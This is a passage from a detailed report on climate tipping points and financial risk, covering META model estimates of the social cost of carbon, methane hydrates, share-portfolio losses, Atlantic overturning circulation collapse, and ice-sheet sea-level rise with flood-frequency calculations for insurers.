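Dietz and colleagues then pooled 32,000 runs in which they varied the emissions scenario, the discounting, the persistence of damage and the size of the methane release. Across these runs, tipping points increase the SCC by 42.8% on average, with a 95% range from −0.3% to 186%, and at least double it in about 10% of runs. That 10% is a share of model runs, not the probability of a catastrophe, and it would change if the modellers gave the extreme assumptions more or less weight.

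The most important result for a risk manager may be that tipping points widen the spread of future consumption. They raise the coefficient of variation of world consumption per person (its standard deviation divided by its mean) by 79% in 2050 and 34% in 2100, while average consumption falls much less. A planner who corrected only the central forecast would therefore miss most of the effect that META estimates.

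### The objection from Keen and colleagues

In a May 2022 letter, *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues disputed the result that tipping points would reduce consumption by only 1.4% at 6 °C of warming. They pointed out that the Earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago, and called such a small loss inconceivable. Timothy Lenton had also co-written the study from which META takes its Amazon module.

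Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Keen et al* that the 1.4% is only the extra loss from tipping, on top of much larger damage from the warming itself. They are right about what the number means, but it is still surprisingly low, partly because of how META accounts for snow and ice. At high temperatures, the effect of snow and ice weakens, which offsets much of the extra warming from methane and permafrost. META counts that offset as a benefit of tipping, although it would belong in the climate model even if nothing tipped.

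Much of the letter concerned harm to things without a market price, such as health and ecosystems. Dietz and colleagues had taken their damage function for these from an older model, MERGE, in which the loss is 2% at 2.5 °C and scales with the square of temperature. Keen and colleagues argued that the 2% came from environmental spending in the mid-1990s, when warming was 0.5 °C. If the loss is 2% at 0.5 °C, the same scaling brings it to nearly 100% at 3.5 °C.

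This was the weakest part of their case. Most of META's results leave out the MERGE function, and adding it raises the effect of tipping on the SCC only from 24.5% to 26.9%. As Dietz and colleagues replied, the alternative curve also seems to treat all American spending on environmental controls in the 1990s as a response to climate change. The objection to a quadratic curve is stronger, because such a curve has no threshold, but most of META's tipping effects do not depend on that curve.

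Keen and colleagues had a stronger objection about the AMOC, which was that META relies on a study in which losing the circulation increases world output, even though other research predicts a catastrophic fall in food production. META's sensitivity tests support this objection. Every slowdown that Dietz and colleagues tried lowers the SCC, and the most severe, a loss of two-thirds of the circulation, lowers it most, by 5.7%. If larger slowdowns always look better for the economy, the model is probably missing the ways in which they do harm.

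The reply accepted that the estimates are probably too low because, as the original paper had already said, the model omits some tipping points, some links between them and some of their effects. The missing effects look far more serious than the missing links. The model leaves out 12 of the 56 possible links, but the links it includes among the costly tipping points add only 1.3 percentage points. Releasing 50 billion tonnes of carbon from the Amazon raises the SCC by only 0.1%, so even doubling that release would make little difference. If losing the forest is very costly, the cost must come through rainfall, farming or the loss of species, none of which META includes. Adding more tipping points only as sources of carbon or sea-level rise would still leave out effects of this kind.

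### Do methane hydrates deserve their large share?

These omissions suggest that 24.5% is too low, but its largest component, the methane hydrate module, is probably much too high. The module comes from a 2013 study and releases up to 50 billion tonnes of methane over 20 years. *Fate of Dissolved Methane from Ocean Floor Seeps* puts natural seabed seepage at about 20 million tonnes a year, or 4% of global methane emissions. The full release in META would therefore average 2.5 billion tonnes a year, about five times today's methane emissions from all sources.

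In 2021, Dietz and colleagues found that methane hydrates could raise the social cost of carbon by anything from 4.1% to 49.2%, depending on which published release scenario they used.

More recent research points to a much slower process. Global Tipping Points' *Methane hydrate destabilisation* (2023) concludes that substantial effects would take centuries to millennia. Heat has to pass through the sediment to reach the hydrates, and microbes consume some of the methane on its way up. *Variations in deep-sea methane seepage linked to millennial-scale changes in bottom water temperatures* gives direct evidence of the delay from a site almost 1,300 metres deep off Svalbard. Bottom water there warmed by about 3 to 5 °C, and methane emissions began to rise only after the warming had continued for 500 to more than 1,000 years.

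The danger is real. *Evidence for massive methane hydrate destabilization during the penultimate interglacial warming* reports chemical traces of a large release during an earlier warm period, when the water warmed most at a depth of around 700 metres. Shallower deposits may respond sooner than those off Svalbard, and the total store is enormous. But evidence of past hydrate breakdown does not support a release of 50 billion tonnes in 20 years.

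In *The risks of climate tipping points for financial investors*, Waidelich, Klaaßen and Steffen (2025) therefore dropped the hydrate module when they used META to value shares. They cite newer modelling in which hydrates release about 0.6 billion tonnes of methane over the century, even with very high emissions. They also dropped the AMOC slowdown. META takes its national temperatures from large climate models in which the circulation already weakens, so a separate module could count the same cooling twice. They moved the snow-and-ice correction into the basic climate model, as META's developers recommend.

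The separate effects in the 2021 results add up to the total, so it is easy to estimate how these changes would affect the SCC. Without hydrates, the increase from tipping falls from 24.5% to about 11%. Without the AMOC and snow-and-ice modules as well, it is about 14.5%, and permafrost contributes more than half of that. The claim that 24.5% is a probable lower bound is therefore weaker than it looked in 2022. The true figure could easily be higher, but only if the harms the model omits would add more to the SCC than a methane release that probably won't happen on the assumed timescale.

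The measures of risk are also in doubt. A sudden release of methane at an unpredictable date would widen the range of outcomes in 2050, and methane's short life in the atmosphere would help explain why the effect is smaller by 2100. Much of the 79% increase in spread may therefore disappear without the methane hydrates in the model.

Other models now use META's numbers without these qualifications. DICE-2023's allowance of 1% of output at 3 °C matches a curve that includes the hydrate release. *Quantifying firm-level risks from nature deterioration* (2025) uses the 28.9% for the six costly tipping points as the increase in environmental damage once a tipping point has been triggered. But 28.9% is the change in the cost of one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, averaged over runs with and without the random events. The damage after a tipping event could be far larger, so a firm that used the average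 for its disaster scenario could underestimate it.

### What tipping does to share prices

Waidelich and colleagues used their revised version of META to ask how much climate change reduces the value of a diversified share portfolio. They assumed that a share is worth the present value of its future dividends, and that a country's dividends are proportional to its output. If climate change lowers a country's output by 5% in 2070, its dividends that year also fall by 5%. They calculated the present value of dividends from 2024 to 2100 with and without climate damage, and took the percentage difference as the loss. They weighted the countries by their share of each index.

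The MSCI World index covers developed markets, and American companies make up 70% of it. The MSCI Emerging Markets index includes China, India and Taiwan. The table shows losses under RCP4.5. Its 95% VaR is the loss that 5% of runs exceed over the whole period to 2100, so it is not comparable with an insurer's one-year VaR.

| Index | Damage assumption | Expected loss without tipping | With tipping | 95% VaR without tipping | With tipping |
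|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI World | No persistence | 1.4% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| MSCI World | Random persistence | 0.7% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| MSCI World | Full persistence | 3.6% | 4.2% | 16.2% | 17.1% |
| Emerging Markets | No persistence | 2.3% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Emerging Markets | Random persistence | 1.9% | 2.3% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Emerging Markets | Full persistence | 11.5% | 15.0% | 22.3% | 25.8% |

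The rows without persistence are the main results, and they use newer damage functions built up from effects on farming, river floods, energy, labour and roads. The other rows use the functions of Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. In the main results, tipping raises the expected loss for the MSCI World by 11% and the VaR by 13%. On an index worth $57 trillion, the increase in expected loss is roughly $90 billion. Permafrost accounts for about four-fifths of that increase.

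Tipping typically raises the expected loss by about 10%, but for emerging markets with full persistence it raises it by about 30%. Even there, the choice of damage function and persistence affects the estimate more than tipping does. An investor who wants a better estimate of climate losses would learn more from finding out whether damage persists than from refining META's current tipping modules.

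Hydrates make a large difference here too. In an earlier version of the study, Waidelich, Klaaßen and colleagues (2024) kept them in and found that tipping raised the expected loss on the MSCI World by 62%. In the 2025 version, restoring all of META's original modules raises it by 44%, and by 75% for Emerging Markets. An early burst of methane affects investors more than it affects the SCC, because the damage occurs while dividends still carry much weight in the valuation.

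That weight falls quickly. For a country with no extra risk premium, Waidelich and colleagues used a discount rate of about 4.6% a year after inflation, based on a premium of five percentage points for holding shares. At that rate, losing a $100 dividend in 2100 reduces today's value by about $3, compared with $22 at a rate of 2%. They used even higher rates for many emerging markets, where most climate damage occurs, and counted nothing after 2100. With a premium of 15 points, typical of investors who demand very high returns, the total loss and the share due to tipping both shrink further, and tipping raises the expected loss by only 7%.

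These rates reflect how investors value shares, not how much weight a government should give to future harm, so a finance ministry shouldn't take a 1.5% loss on the MSCI World as a sign that climate damage is small. The estimated losses are also larger for later investors. For an investor who starts in 2044 and looks ahead to 2120, the expected loss is 2.4% and the VaR is 5.2%.

Climate damage could also change the discount rate, which a model with a fixed rate leaves out. In a valuation study by the EDHEC Climate Institute, the discount rate falls as damage makes people poorer, which raises the value of the remaining dividends and offsets some of the loss. The study still finds that the effect on share values can be substantial, particularly with tipping points. Even if the losses are spread over decades, share prices could fall in a single day if investors changed their minds about the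 climate and marked down decades of dividends.

Waidelich and colleagues separately tested a full collapse of the AMOC. They gave it a yearly probability of 0.03% at 1.5 °C of warming and 0.13% at 3 °C, and assumed it would gradually reduce world output by 15% over 50 years. Including the collapse raises the expected loss on the MSCI World only from 1.5% to 1.6%, but it raises the 99% VaR from 4.7% to 5.7%. In the worst runs, the index loses almost 15% of its value. The assumed 15% fall in output comes from Cai, Lenton and Lontzek's 2016 study, and nobody has derived it from the physical effects of a collapse.

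## A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

To work out the cost of a collapse from its physical effects, a modeller has to start with what the AMOC does. It carries warm, salty water north through the Atlantic. In the seas around Greenland and Norway the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. At the latitude of Florida the flow averages about 17 sverdrups (Sv). The heat it carries there is equivalent to about a million power stations, according to an oceanographer interviewed by Keating, in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*

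### The salt feedback

Salt helps the northern water sink, and the current delivers the salt. If rain or meltwater dilutes the surface, less water sinks and the current slows. It then brings less salt north, so the surface becomes fresher still. A slower current also brings less heat, which should help the water sink, but the atmosphere quickly evens out temperature differences and has little effect on differences in salt.

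In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that this feedback can give the ocean two stable states. His model has two boxes of water, one tropical and one polar, and the flow between them is proportional to their difference in density. If the temperature difference stays constant, the steady flow q satisfies

q = q₀ − cF / q

where q₀ is the flow that the temperature difference alone would drive, F is the amount of fresh water entering the polar box each second, and c is a constant. The feedback is in the last term. When q is small, fresh water builds up in the north, so the same F slows the current more.

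If q₀ is 20 Sv, three-quarters of the fresh water that the circulation can withstand slows it to 15 Sv, and the remaining quarter slows it to 10 Sv. With any more fresh water, the equation has no solution and the circulation collapses.

*Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Dijkstra, van Westen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this behaviour in more realistic models. In one full climate model, the circulation collapsed when researchers slowly raised the extra fresh water to about 0.5 Sv, and recovered only after they cut it to about 0.1 Sv. Greenland currently adds about 0.01 Sv. But the simulation kept greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels. Global warming also makes the surface water lighter, so in reality less meltwater would probably be enough to cause a collapse.

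### Weakening, tipping and collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" for different events. Any fall in the circulation's flow is a weakening. The circulation tips when the salt feedback takes over and sustains the decline. Most modellers count it as collapsed once its flow is below about 6 Sv, or has lost 80% of its original strength, because at that point the circulation carries very little heat. Collapse could come a century or more after tipping. René van Westen, an oceanographer at Utrecht University, points out that a circulation still running at 12 Sv in 2100 could already have tipped.

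A circulation can also collapse without tipping. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a climate model in which the Greenland ice sheet melts as the world warms. The flow fell steadily, by about 1.6 Sv per degree, from 17 Sv to about 6 Sv at 7 °C of warming. When the modelled world cooled again, the flow recovered along much the same path. But cooling from such a high temperature took centuries in the model, so people living through a reversible collapse might not be able to tell it from an irreversible one.

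### What the measurements show

Continuous measurement began in 2004, when the RAPID project moored instruments across the Atlantic between the Bahamas and the Canary Islands. The flow's yearly average was 18–19 Sv in 2004–08 and 15–17 Sv in 2011–20. Over 2004–23 it fell by about 1 Sv a decade, with a range of 0.4 to 1.6.

The decline was uneven. Much of it came in 2007–11, and a 2023 review attributes that drop mainly to wind and other natural changes over the North Atlantic. *A pause in the weakening of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* reports a pause since the early 2010s. Xing (2026) found a general decline in deep currents along the western side of the ocean. DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *Crucial ocean current in 20-year slowdown, study finds*, reports a slowdown of about 10% since the early 2000s.

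The instruments have recorded a weaker current, but not for long enough to establish why it weakened. One estimate is that scientists will need data until at least 2033 to separate human influence from natural swings. Even a clear trend would be little help in estimating how close the circulation is to a tipping point. In Stommel's model, the flow weakens gently until it nears the tipping point and then falls steeply, so a slow decline could occur whether the circulation is safe or in danger.

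Evidence from before 2004 is indirect. Reconstructions from sediments and sea temperatures suggest the AMOC has weakened by about 15% since the mid-20th century. Climate models do not reliably reproduce this history. *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening* (McCarthy and Caesar, 2023) found that models and observations often disagree even about whether the circulation was strengthening or weakening.

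### How much weaker by 2100?

In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded that the circulation will very likely weaken further this century. In the models it used, the flow falls by 24% by 2100 with low emissions (range 4–46%) and by 39% with very high emissions (17–55%). The IPCC has low confidence in these numbers.

AMOC projections vary more between models than between emissions paths. Some models start with an AMOC that is too strong or too weak. Most cannot resolve the small eddies that move heat and salt, and many have the wrong surface salinity. Researchers try to correct for these errors by giving more weight to models that match observations, or by adjusting projections for known biases.

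Two recent studies correct model projections of AMOC weakening in opposite directions. Portmann, Swingedouw and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Science Advances* that the AMOC will be 51 ± 8% weaker in 2091–2100 than in 1850–1900 under medium emissions, compared with 32 ± 37% in the uncorrected models. According to To Vima, much of the correction comes from errors in surface salinity. Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change* describes work by Bonan and colleagues (2025), who used the relationship between the depth of the circulation and the density of the water. They expect a weakening of only 18–43%, even with very high emissions. The two ranges meet only at 43%, although the lower one assumes more warming. Planners have no good reason to treat 51% as the new central estimate until oceanographers can explain which observations are the better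 guide.

Most of the IPCC's models also leave out meltwater from Greenland. Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026), in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, found that including even a high estimate of the melt weakened the AMOC by only an extra 0.9 Sv over this century. The extra weakening reached about 2.5 Sv by the end of the 22nd century.

### How likely is a collapse?

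The IPCC has medium confidence that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly before 2100, down from high confidence in earlier assessments. It defines an abrupt collapse as one that takes about 30 years or less.

In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide in 34 climate models. After 90 years the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) had weakened by between 20% and 81%, but it had not stopped in any model. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep pulling deep water to the surface, and water must sink somewhere else to replace it. The AMOC could stop only if enough water sank in the Pacific instead. A Pacific circulation developed in almost every model, but it was too weak to take the AMOC's place.

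This is good evidence against a complete halt but weaker evidence against a harmful collapse, because a loss of 81% meets the 80% threshold that other researchers use to define a collapse. The test also depends on models that many oceanographers consider too stable.

Other studies estimate the chance of tipping or look beyond 2100. Van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues (2024) combined simulations with observations in *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change*. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined simulations that ran past 2100. Romanou and colleagues (2023) ran the same moderate-emissions simulation ten times in one model. GeoGarage (2026) reports a model-based estimate of the chance that a collapse is already unavoidable.

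| Source | Event | Emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (2021) | Abrupt collapse before 2100 | All scenarios | Not expected (medium confidence) |
| Baker and colleagues | Complete halt within 90 years | Carbon dioxide quadrupled | 0 of 34 models |
| Romanou and colleagues | Sustained collapse | Moderate | 2 of 10 runs |
| van Westen and colleagues | Tipping before 2100 | Medium | More than 50% |
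| van Westen and colleagues | Tipping before 2100 | High | At least 90% |
| Drijfhout and colleagues | Shutdown after 2100 | Low | 25% of runs |
| Drijfhout and colleagues | Shutdown after 2100 | Medium | 30% of runs |
| Drijfhout and colleagues | Shutdown after 2100 | Very high | 67% of runs |
| GeoGarage | Collapse already locked in | – | 10–23% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the second column. If the AMOC tips in 2063, a possible date according to one 2025 study, and then takes a century to collapse, the IPCC's statement will still have been correct. Dijkstra and van Westen therefore focus on the start of a collapse in their review *The Probability of an AMOC Collapse Onset in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), and also examine whether current models can represent the AMOC's stability well enough.

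The last column mixes different kinds of numbers. A share of model runs isn't a probability, because models have code and errors in common. Small samples add more uncertainty. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues, 2026) notes that two collapses in ten runs suggest a 20% chance, with a large margin of error. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, without accounting for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

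Some researchers have looked for warning signs in past data instead of relying on models. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and one 2023 study used this slowing to predict a collapse between 2037 and 2109. Ben-Yami (2024) examined that prediction and found that historical data are too uncertain to support a date. The warning signs may still show that the circulation has lost stability.

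The temperature threshold is no more certain than the date. The 2025 study that gave 2063 puts it at about 2.5 °C, well below the NGFS note's central value of 4 °C. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) argues that a single temperature may be meaningless because stability also depends on how fast the climate changes. Guo and colleagues tested this by doubling and tripling the rate of emissions in their model, which made almost no difference.

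Researchers also disagree about whether the AMOC would recover from a collapse. It recovered in simulations by Mehling and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, but both teams used versions of the same model, EC-Earth3, so their results are not independent. In a simpler model at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, the AMOC recovered at the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide but not at 350 parts per million or more, and today's level is about 430. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that a second, much weaker state is possible under present conditions, but this does not mean that the AMOC is about to enter it. Their review is compatible with Baker and colleagues' study, and Richard Wood of Britain's Met Office is an author of both.

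A risk manager can reasonably treat a sudden stop in the next few decades as unlikely and tipping this century as a serious possibility, but no single probability for either is defensible. Geoff Vallis, who worked with Baker, compared the position to home insurance, according to Insurance Journal. He thinks his house is very unlikely to burn down, but he insures it anyway.

### The climate after a collapse

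van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, produced the first tipping event in a widely used complex climate model. They kept greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels and slowly added fresh water. It took 1,750 years and six Greenlands' worth of ice, according to Skeptical Science, which makes the simulation a poor guide to timing. By the end of the collapse, London's average February temperature had fallen by 15 °C.

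A collapse would happen in a warmer world. *Ocean current 'collapse' could trigger 'profound cooling' in northern Europe* (Keating, 2025) describes a study by van Westen and Michiel Baatsen that combined a collapse with about 2 °C of global warming. In this simulation, London's winters average 1.9 °C, and once in ten years the temperature falls to about −19 °C. The one-in-ten-year extremes are −18 °C in Paris, −30 °C in Edinburgh and −48 °C in Oslo, where the temperature stays below freezing all day on 169 days a year. In February, sea ice reaches much of the coast of Great Britain. Summers cool only slightly, so people would need buildings and power systems that cope with both extreme cold and heatwaves.

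With 4 °C of global warming, the extra heat outweighs the loss of the current and northern Europe warms overall. Whether Europe warms or cools therefore depends on how much the rest of the world has warmed when the AMOC collapses. The simulations describe a climate that has had about 200 years to settle, and Alejandra Sanchez-Franks of Britain's National Oceanography Centre warns against using them to predict the first decades after a collapse.

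Northern Europe would cool much more than southern Europe, and the sharper contrast would bring more winter storms and larger day-to-day swings in temperature.

Outside Europe, a collapse would mainly affect rainfall. The tropical rain belt would shift south, which could weaken the African and Asian monsoons and strengthen those of the southern hemisphere. In the 2024 simulation, the Amazon's wet and dry seasons switched. Southern Europe would also have more drought.

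The current also affects sea level. The sea surface slopes across a strong current, and off the eastern United States it is lower on the coastal side. When the current slows, the slope flattens and the water at the coast rises. The AMOC temporarily weakened by 30% in 2009–10, and sea level north of New York City rose by 128 mm over the two years. A 2015 study identified the weaker current as one of two causes.

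The most specific estimate of the effect on farming is for Britain. A 2020 study in *Nature Food* found that a collapse could end arable farming across most of the country, mainly by reducing rainfall, and that the lost output would be about ten times the effect of climate change without a collapse.

### Why a weaker current looked like a benefit

Economists have found that a weaker AMOC would benefit the world, which seems odd given these effects. Their models, like META with its 1.4% reduction in the social cost of carbon, included only the change in surface temperature.

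Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo also accounted for the carbon dioxide that sinking water carries into the deep ocean. A warmer ocean absorbs less carbon too, so they isolated the effect of a weaker AMOC by using a climate model in which carbon dioxide entered the sea but did not warm the air. They then added fresh water to slow the circulation by different amounts. The ocean's carbon uptake fell almost linearly, by about 23 million tonnes of carbon a year for each sverdrup lost.

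They applied this to seven climate models in which the AMOC weakens by 20–50% by 2100 under medium emissions. By then, the ocean has stored 3.9–12.4 billion tonnes less carbon, roughly what the world emits from fossil fuels in five to fifteen months. This adds less than 1% to global warming. In META, the extra damage through 2200 has a present value of $3.1–8.4 trillion.

The trillions in the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's headline about the study, *Weaker Ocean Circulation Could Cost Trillions*, are the cost of the extra carbon alone, before subtracting any benefit from cooling. The extra carbon raises the social cost of carbon by 0.5–1.63%, which outweighs META's benefit from cooling only near the top of that range. The study shows that the sign of the net cost is uncertain, and that a single missing effect is large enough to change it.

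Other work supports the size of the carbon effect. *Response of atmospheric pCO2 to a strong AMOC weakening* also describes the response as small, with atmospheric CO2 rising by 0.44 parts per million for each sverdrup lost under low emissions and 1.3 under high emissions. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo found that the carbon effect matters most, in relative terms, when emissions are low. The AMOC weakens by similar amounts in all scenarios until late in the century, so the extra warming is a larger share of total warming in low-emission scenarios.

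In *Assessing the effect of AMOC-induced temperature patterns*, Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the cooling by recalculating each country's response and allowing for the weakening already in META's temperature patterns. The cooling still lowers the social cost of carbon, but only because it lowers the global average temperature; its distribution across countries raises the cost. This makes sense in a model where cold countries gain from warming, because a weaker AMOC cools already cold countries the most.

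The benefit thus depends on a lower global average temperature, which a full collapse might not provide for long. *AMOC collapse could turn Southern Ocean into carbon source* (2026) describes the Potsdam institute's simulations, in which deep water releases enough carbon over several centuries to make the world 0.17–0.27 °C warmer. In one scenario the Arctic cools by 7 °C while the Antarctic warms by 6 °C. A damage function that used only the global average would include about a quarter of a degree of warming and miss these regional changes.

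### What a temperature-only damage function misses

Using national temperatures solves part of this problem, but an annual average still hides differences between seasons. If a country's winters cool by 8 °C and its other seasons stay the same, its annual average falls by 2 °C. The damage function treats this as mild cooling all year round, although the cost of burst pipes, blocked railways and power failures comes almost entirely from winter extremes.

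Economists also estimate these functions from ordinary variation between years. A cold British winter shows how an economy copes when temperatures are a few degrees below normal and its houses and power stations were designed for roughly those conditions. It provides little evidence about −19 °C, or about the cost of rebuilding for a different climate. In the very long run, a rebuilt Britain might do as well as other cold countries now do. Much of the loss would come during the transition, while people still used what they had built for the old climate.

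A function of temperature alone also leaves out rainfall, so the model might record a gain in a country that cools slightly and loses most of its crops to drought. Even a model with a farming sector could understate the harm. Farming accounts for less than 1% of British output, so the loss of nearly all arable crops would look small in national accounts. Britain could import food, but that would be harder if the monsoons had weakened and harvests had failed elsewhere at the same time.

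*Quantifying AMOC Uncertainty in European Climate Damage Projections* (Schaumann, 2026) sets out a way to calculate how much of the uncertainty about European climate damage comes from the AMOC. The method will help with temperature effects, but the effects on farming, energy and infrastructure need separate models.

The oceanographer María Paz Chidichimo told Live Science, in *'Nations need to prepare now'*, that focusing heavily on a collapse may not be the most helpful approach, because changes in the AMOC already have economic effects. Weakening would raise sea level on the American coast even without a collapse, so a city can plan for that rise without first settling how likely a collapse is.

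### From the ocean to insurance claims

None of the climate studies above estimates insured losses. They describe some of the physical changes an insurer would need to know about to make such an estimate, and the missing information differs between types of cover.

To estimate windstorm losses after a collapse, insurers still need to know how many damaging storms would reach insured property and how strong they would be. Damage may not rise in proportion to the number of storms, because a few severe ones usually cause most of the loss. In *Impacts of an AMOC collapse on the North Atlantic jet stream*, Hermoso and Raible (2026) plan to track storms in detailed simulations of Europe at 2 °C of warming, with and without a collapse, but their abstract gives no results. An insurer could eventually use these simulated storms in a catastrophe model in place of storms based on the past century.

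Freeze losses might be the easiest to underestimate. British home insurance normally covers burst pipes, and in an ordinary winter the claims are scattered. At −19 °C they would come from a large part of the country in the same week. A power cut would make this much worse by leaving homes unheated, as happened in Texas in February 2021. The simulations provide temperatures for individual cities, so an insurer could roughly estimate these losses now, but it would have to guess how pipes and power networks would perform in cold they have never been exposed to.

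Crop insurance usually pays when a harvest falls short of what the farm would normally produce. In the first dry years, claims could be very large. If the drought persisted, the expected harvest would fall, and insurers would reduce the cover or stop offering it. The loss would then pass to farmers and governments, so insured crop losses could be low even while economic losses were very high. A reinsurer covering several regions could also face poor harvests in Europe, Africa and Asia in the same year.

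An insurer can start estimating coastal flood losses from a measured event, the 128 mm rise in sea level near New York. That rise was temporary, but a lasting rise of the same size would lift every storm surge by about the same amount, and water would enter buildings that it had previously just missed. To estimate the insured loss, the insurer would also need each building's elevation, its flood defences and the terms of its policy. Much of the American loss would fall on the federal flood insurance programme, since private insurers cover only a small share of homes against flooding.

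## Ice-sheet loss and insured coastal property

Melting ice sheets add water to the ocean, whereas a slowing Atlantic current raises the sea along some coasts by moving water already there. Greenland holds enough ice to raise global sea level by about 7 metres, and the most vulnerable parts of West Antarctica hold enough for about 3 metres more. Neither can melt completely within the life of a mortgage, so insurers and lenders mainly need to know how fast the sea will rise over the next few decades, and whether the ice could make it rise much faster than the standard projections.

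### Two ways to pass a point of no return

As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air. The air warms by roughly 6 °C per kilometre of descent, so ice that has dropped 200 metres sits in air about 1.2 °C warmer. The ice sheet passes a point of no return when it loses more ice each year than snowfall replaces and the sinking surface keeps widening the gap.

Most of West Antarctica is too cold for much surface melting, but its ice is vulnerable from below. Much of it rests on rock that lies below sea level and slopes down inland. Near the coast, the ice lifts off the rock at the grounding line and floats as an ice shelf. The shelf presses against islands and the sides of bays, which holds back the ice behind it. When warm seawater thins the shelf from below, the ice behind it flows faster and the grounding line retreats.

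Where the bed deepens inland, the grounding line retreats into thicker ice. In a standard theory that Christian Schoof published in 2007, the flow into the sea rises with almost the fifth power of thickness, so ice that is 10% thicker discharges nearly 60% more. The extra loss causes more retreat, which can continue without further warming until the grounding line reaches a ridge or the remaining ice shelf holds the ice back.

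Even then the ice has to flow to the coast, which takes centuries. If the losses were spread evenly over the central timescales in the NGFS note, the Greenland ice sheet would add 0.7 mm a year to sea level and the West Antarctic ice sheet 1.5 mm. Over the shortest timescales in the note's ranges, they would add 7 mm and 6 mm a year. For comparison, the sea at Southend, in the Thames Estuary, rose by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. A planner who learns that the Greenland ice sheet has tipped therefore still knows little about flood levels in 2060. The long delay also helps explain why the ice-sheet modules in META, which counts damage only to 2200, add less than 5% to the social cost of carbon.

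### How high by 2100?

The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a likely rise in global mean sea level by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, of 0.32–0.62 m with low emissions, 0.44–0.76 m with medium emissions and 0.63–1.01 m with very high emissions. These ranges leave out ice-sheet processes that the panel considered too poorly understood. With very high emissions, the panel could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150, though it had low confidence in these higher figures.

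Much of that high-end case depends on ice-cliff collapse. If an ice shelf disappears, it leaves a cliff at the grounding line, and a cliff rising more than about 100 metres above the water may break under its own weight. Where the bed deepens inland, each break could expose a taller cliff. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard estimated that Antarctica, partly through such collapse, could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 if emissions were very high. In 2021, DeConto revised the estimate to 0.34 metres, also for very high emissions.

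In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues used three ice-sheet models to test whether removing the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier, one of West Antarctica's largest, would cause runaway retreat of its ice cliff this century. It did not in any of the models. When they forced the modelled glacier back to expose a taller cliff, the ice thinned quickly and the cliff stabilised. Thwaites could still retreat through the slower process that Schoof described.

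The dispute also matters for more recent work. *Quantifying UK coastal flood exposure under future sea-level rise to 2300* (Palmer, Savage and colleagues, 2026) includes ice-cliff collapse in two of its five possible futures for the British coast, both of which assume very high emissions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study modelling impact of sea-level rise*, Natasha Barlow of the engineering consultancy Haskoning notes that modellers preparing scenarios for the next IPCC assessment no longer consider such emissions plausible this century. She thinks both cases are still worth including because runaway ice loss remains possible over longer periods.

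Rob Larter of the British Antarctic Survey argues that rapid ice loss might not require a very hot world. The IPCC tied the fastest sea-level rise to very high emissions because it relied on a model in which ice shelves collapse only after extensive surface melting, but recent observations show some shelves in terminal decline from melting at their base alone. Chris Stokes and colleagues had similarly argued in 2025 that even today's warming, if it lasts, would probably raise sea levels by several metres over the coming centuries.

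Larter's point weakens one condition for ice-cliff collapse, the loss of the shelf, but the exposed cliff must still fail faster than the ice behind it thins. The case for a sea-level rise of nearly 2 m by 2100 therefore looks somewhat weaker than in 2021, and the case for several metres in later centuries looks stronger, though nobody has a defensible probability for either.

### What 30 centimetres does to the odds of a flood

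A much smaller rise is enough to upset an insurer's prices. Engineers often describe the highest water level of each year with a Gumbel distribution, a curve whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. For rare floods, the chance that the year's highest water exceeds a level x is approximately

P ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

where μ is the most common yearly maximum and β, the scale, describes how much the maximum varies from year to year. If the sea rises by r and storms stay the same, every maximum rises by r, which multiplies the chance of a flood by e^(r/β). With a scale of 0.15 m, a rise of 0.3 m multiplies it by e², or about 7.4. A 1-in-100-year flood becomes roughly a 1-in-14-year flood.

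The last column below uses the full Gumbel formula instead of the approximation.

| Sea-level rise | Multiplier, e^(r/β) | Yearly chance of what was a 1% flood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 m | 7.4 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 m | 28 | 25% |
| 0.7 m | 106 | 66% |
| 1.0 m | 786 | More than 99.9% |

The approximation works only while floods remain rare. At 0.5 m it gives 28% instead of 25%, and at 0.7 m it gives an impossible 106%. By then the water exceeds the old flood level about once a year on average. With a further rise, ordinary high tides reach that level, and the highest water of the year is no longer a good measure of how often a street floods.

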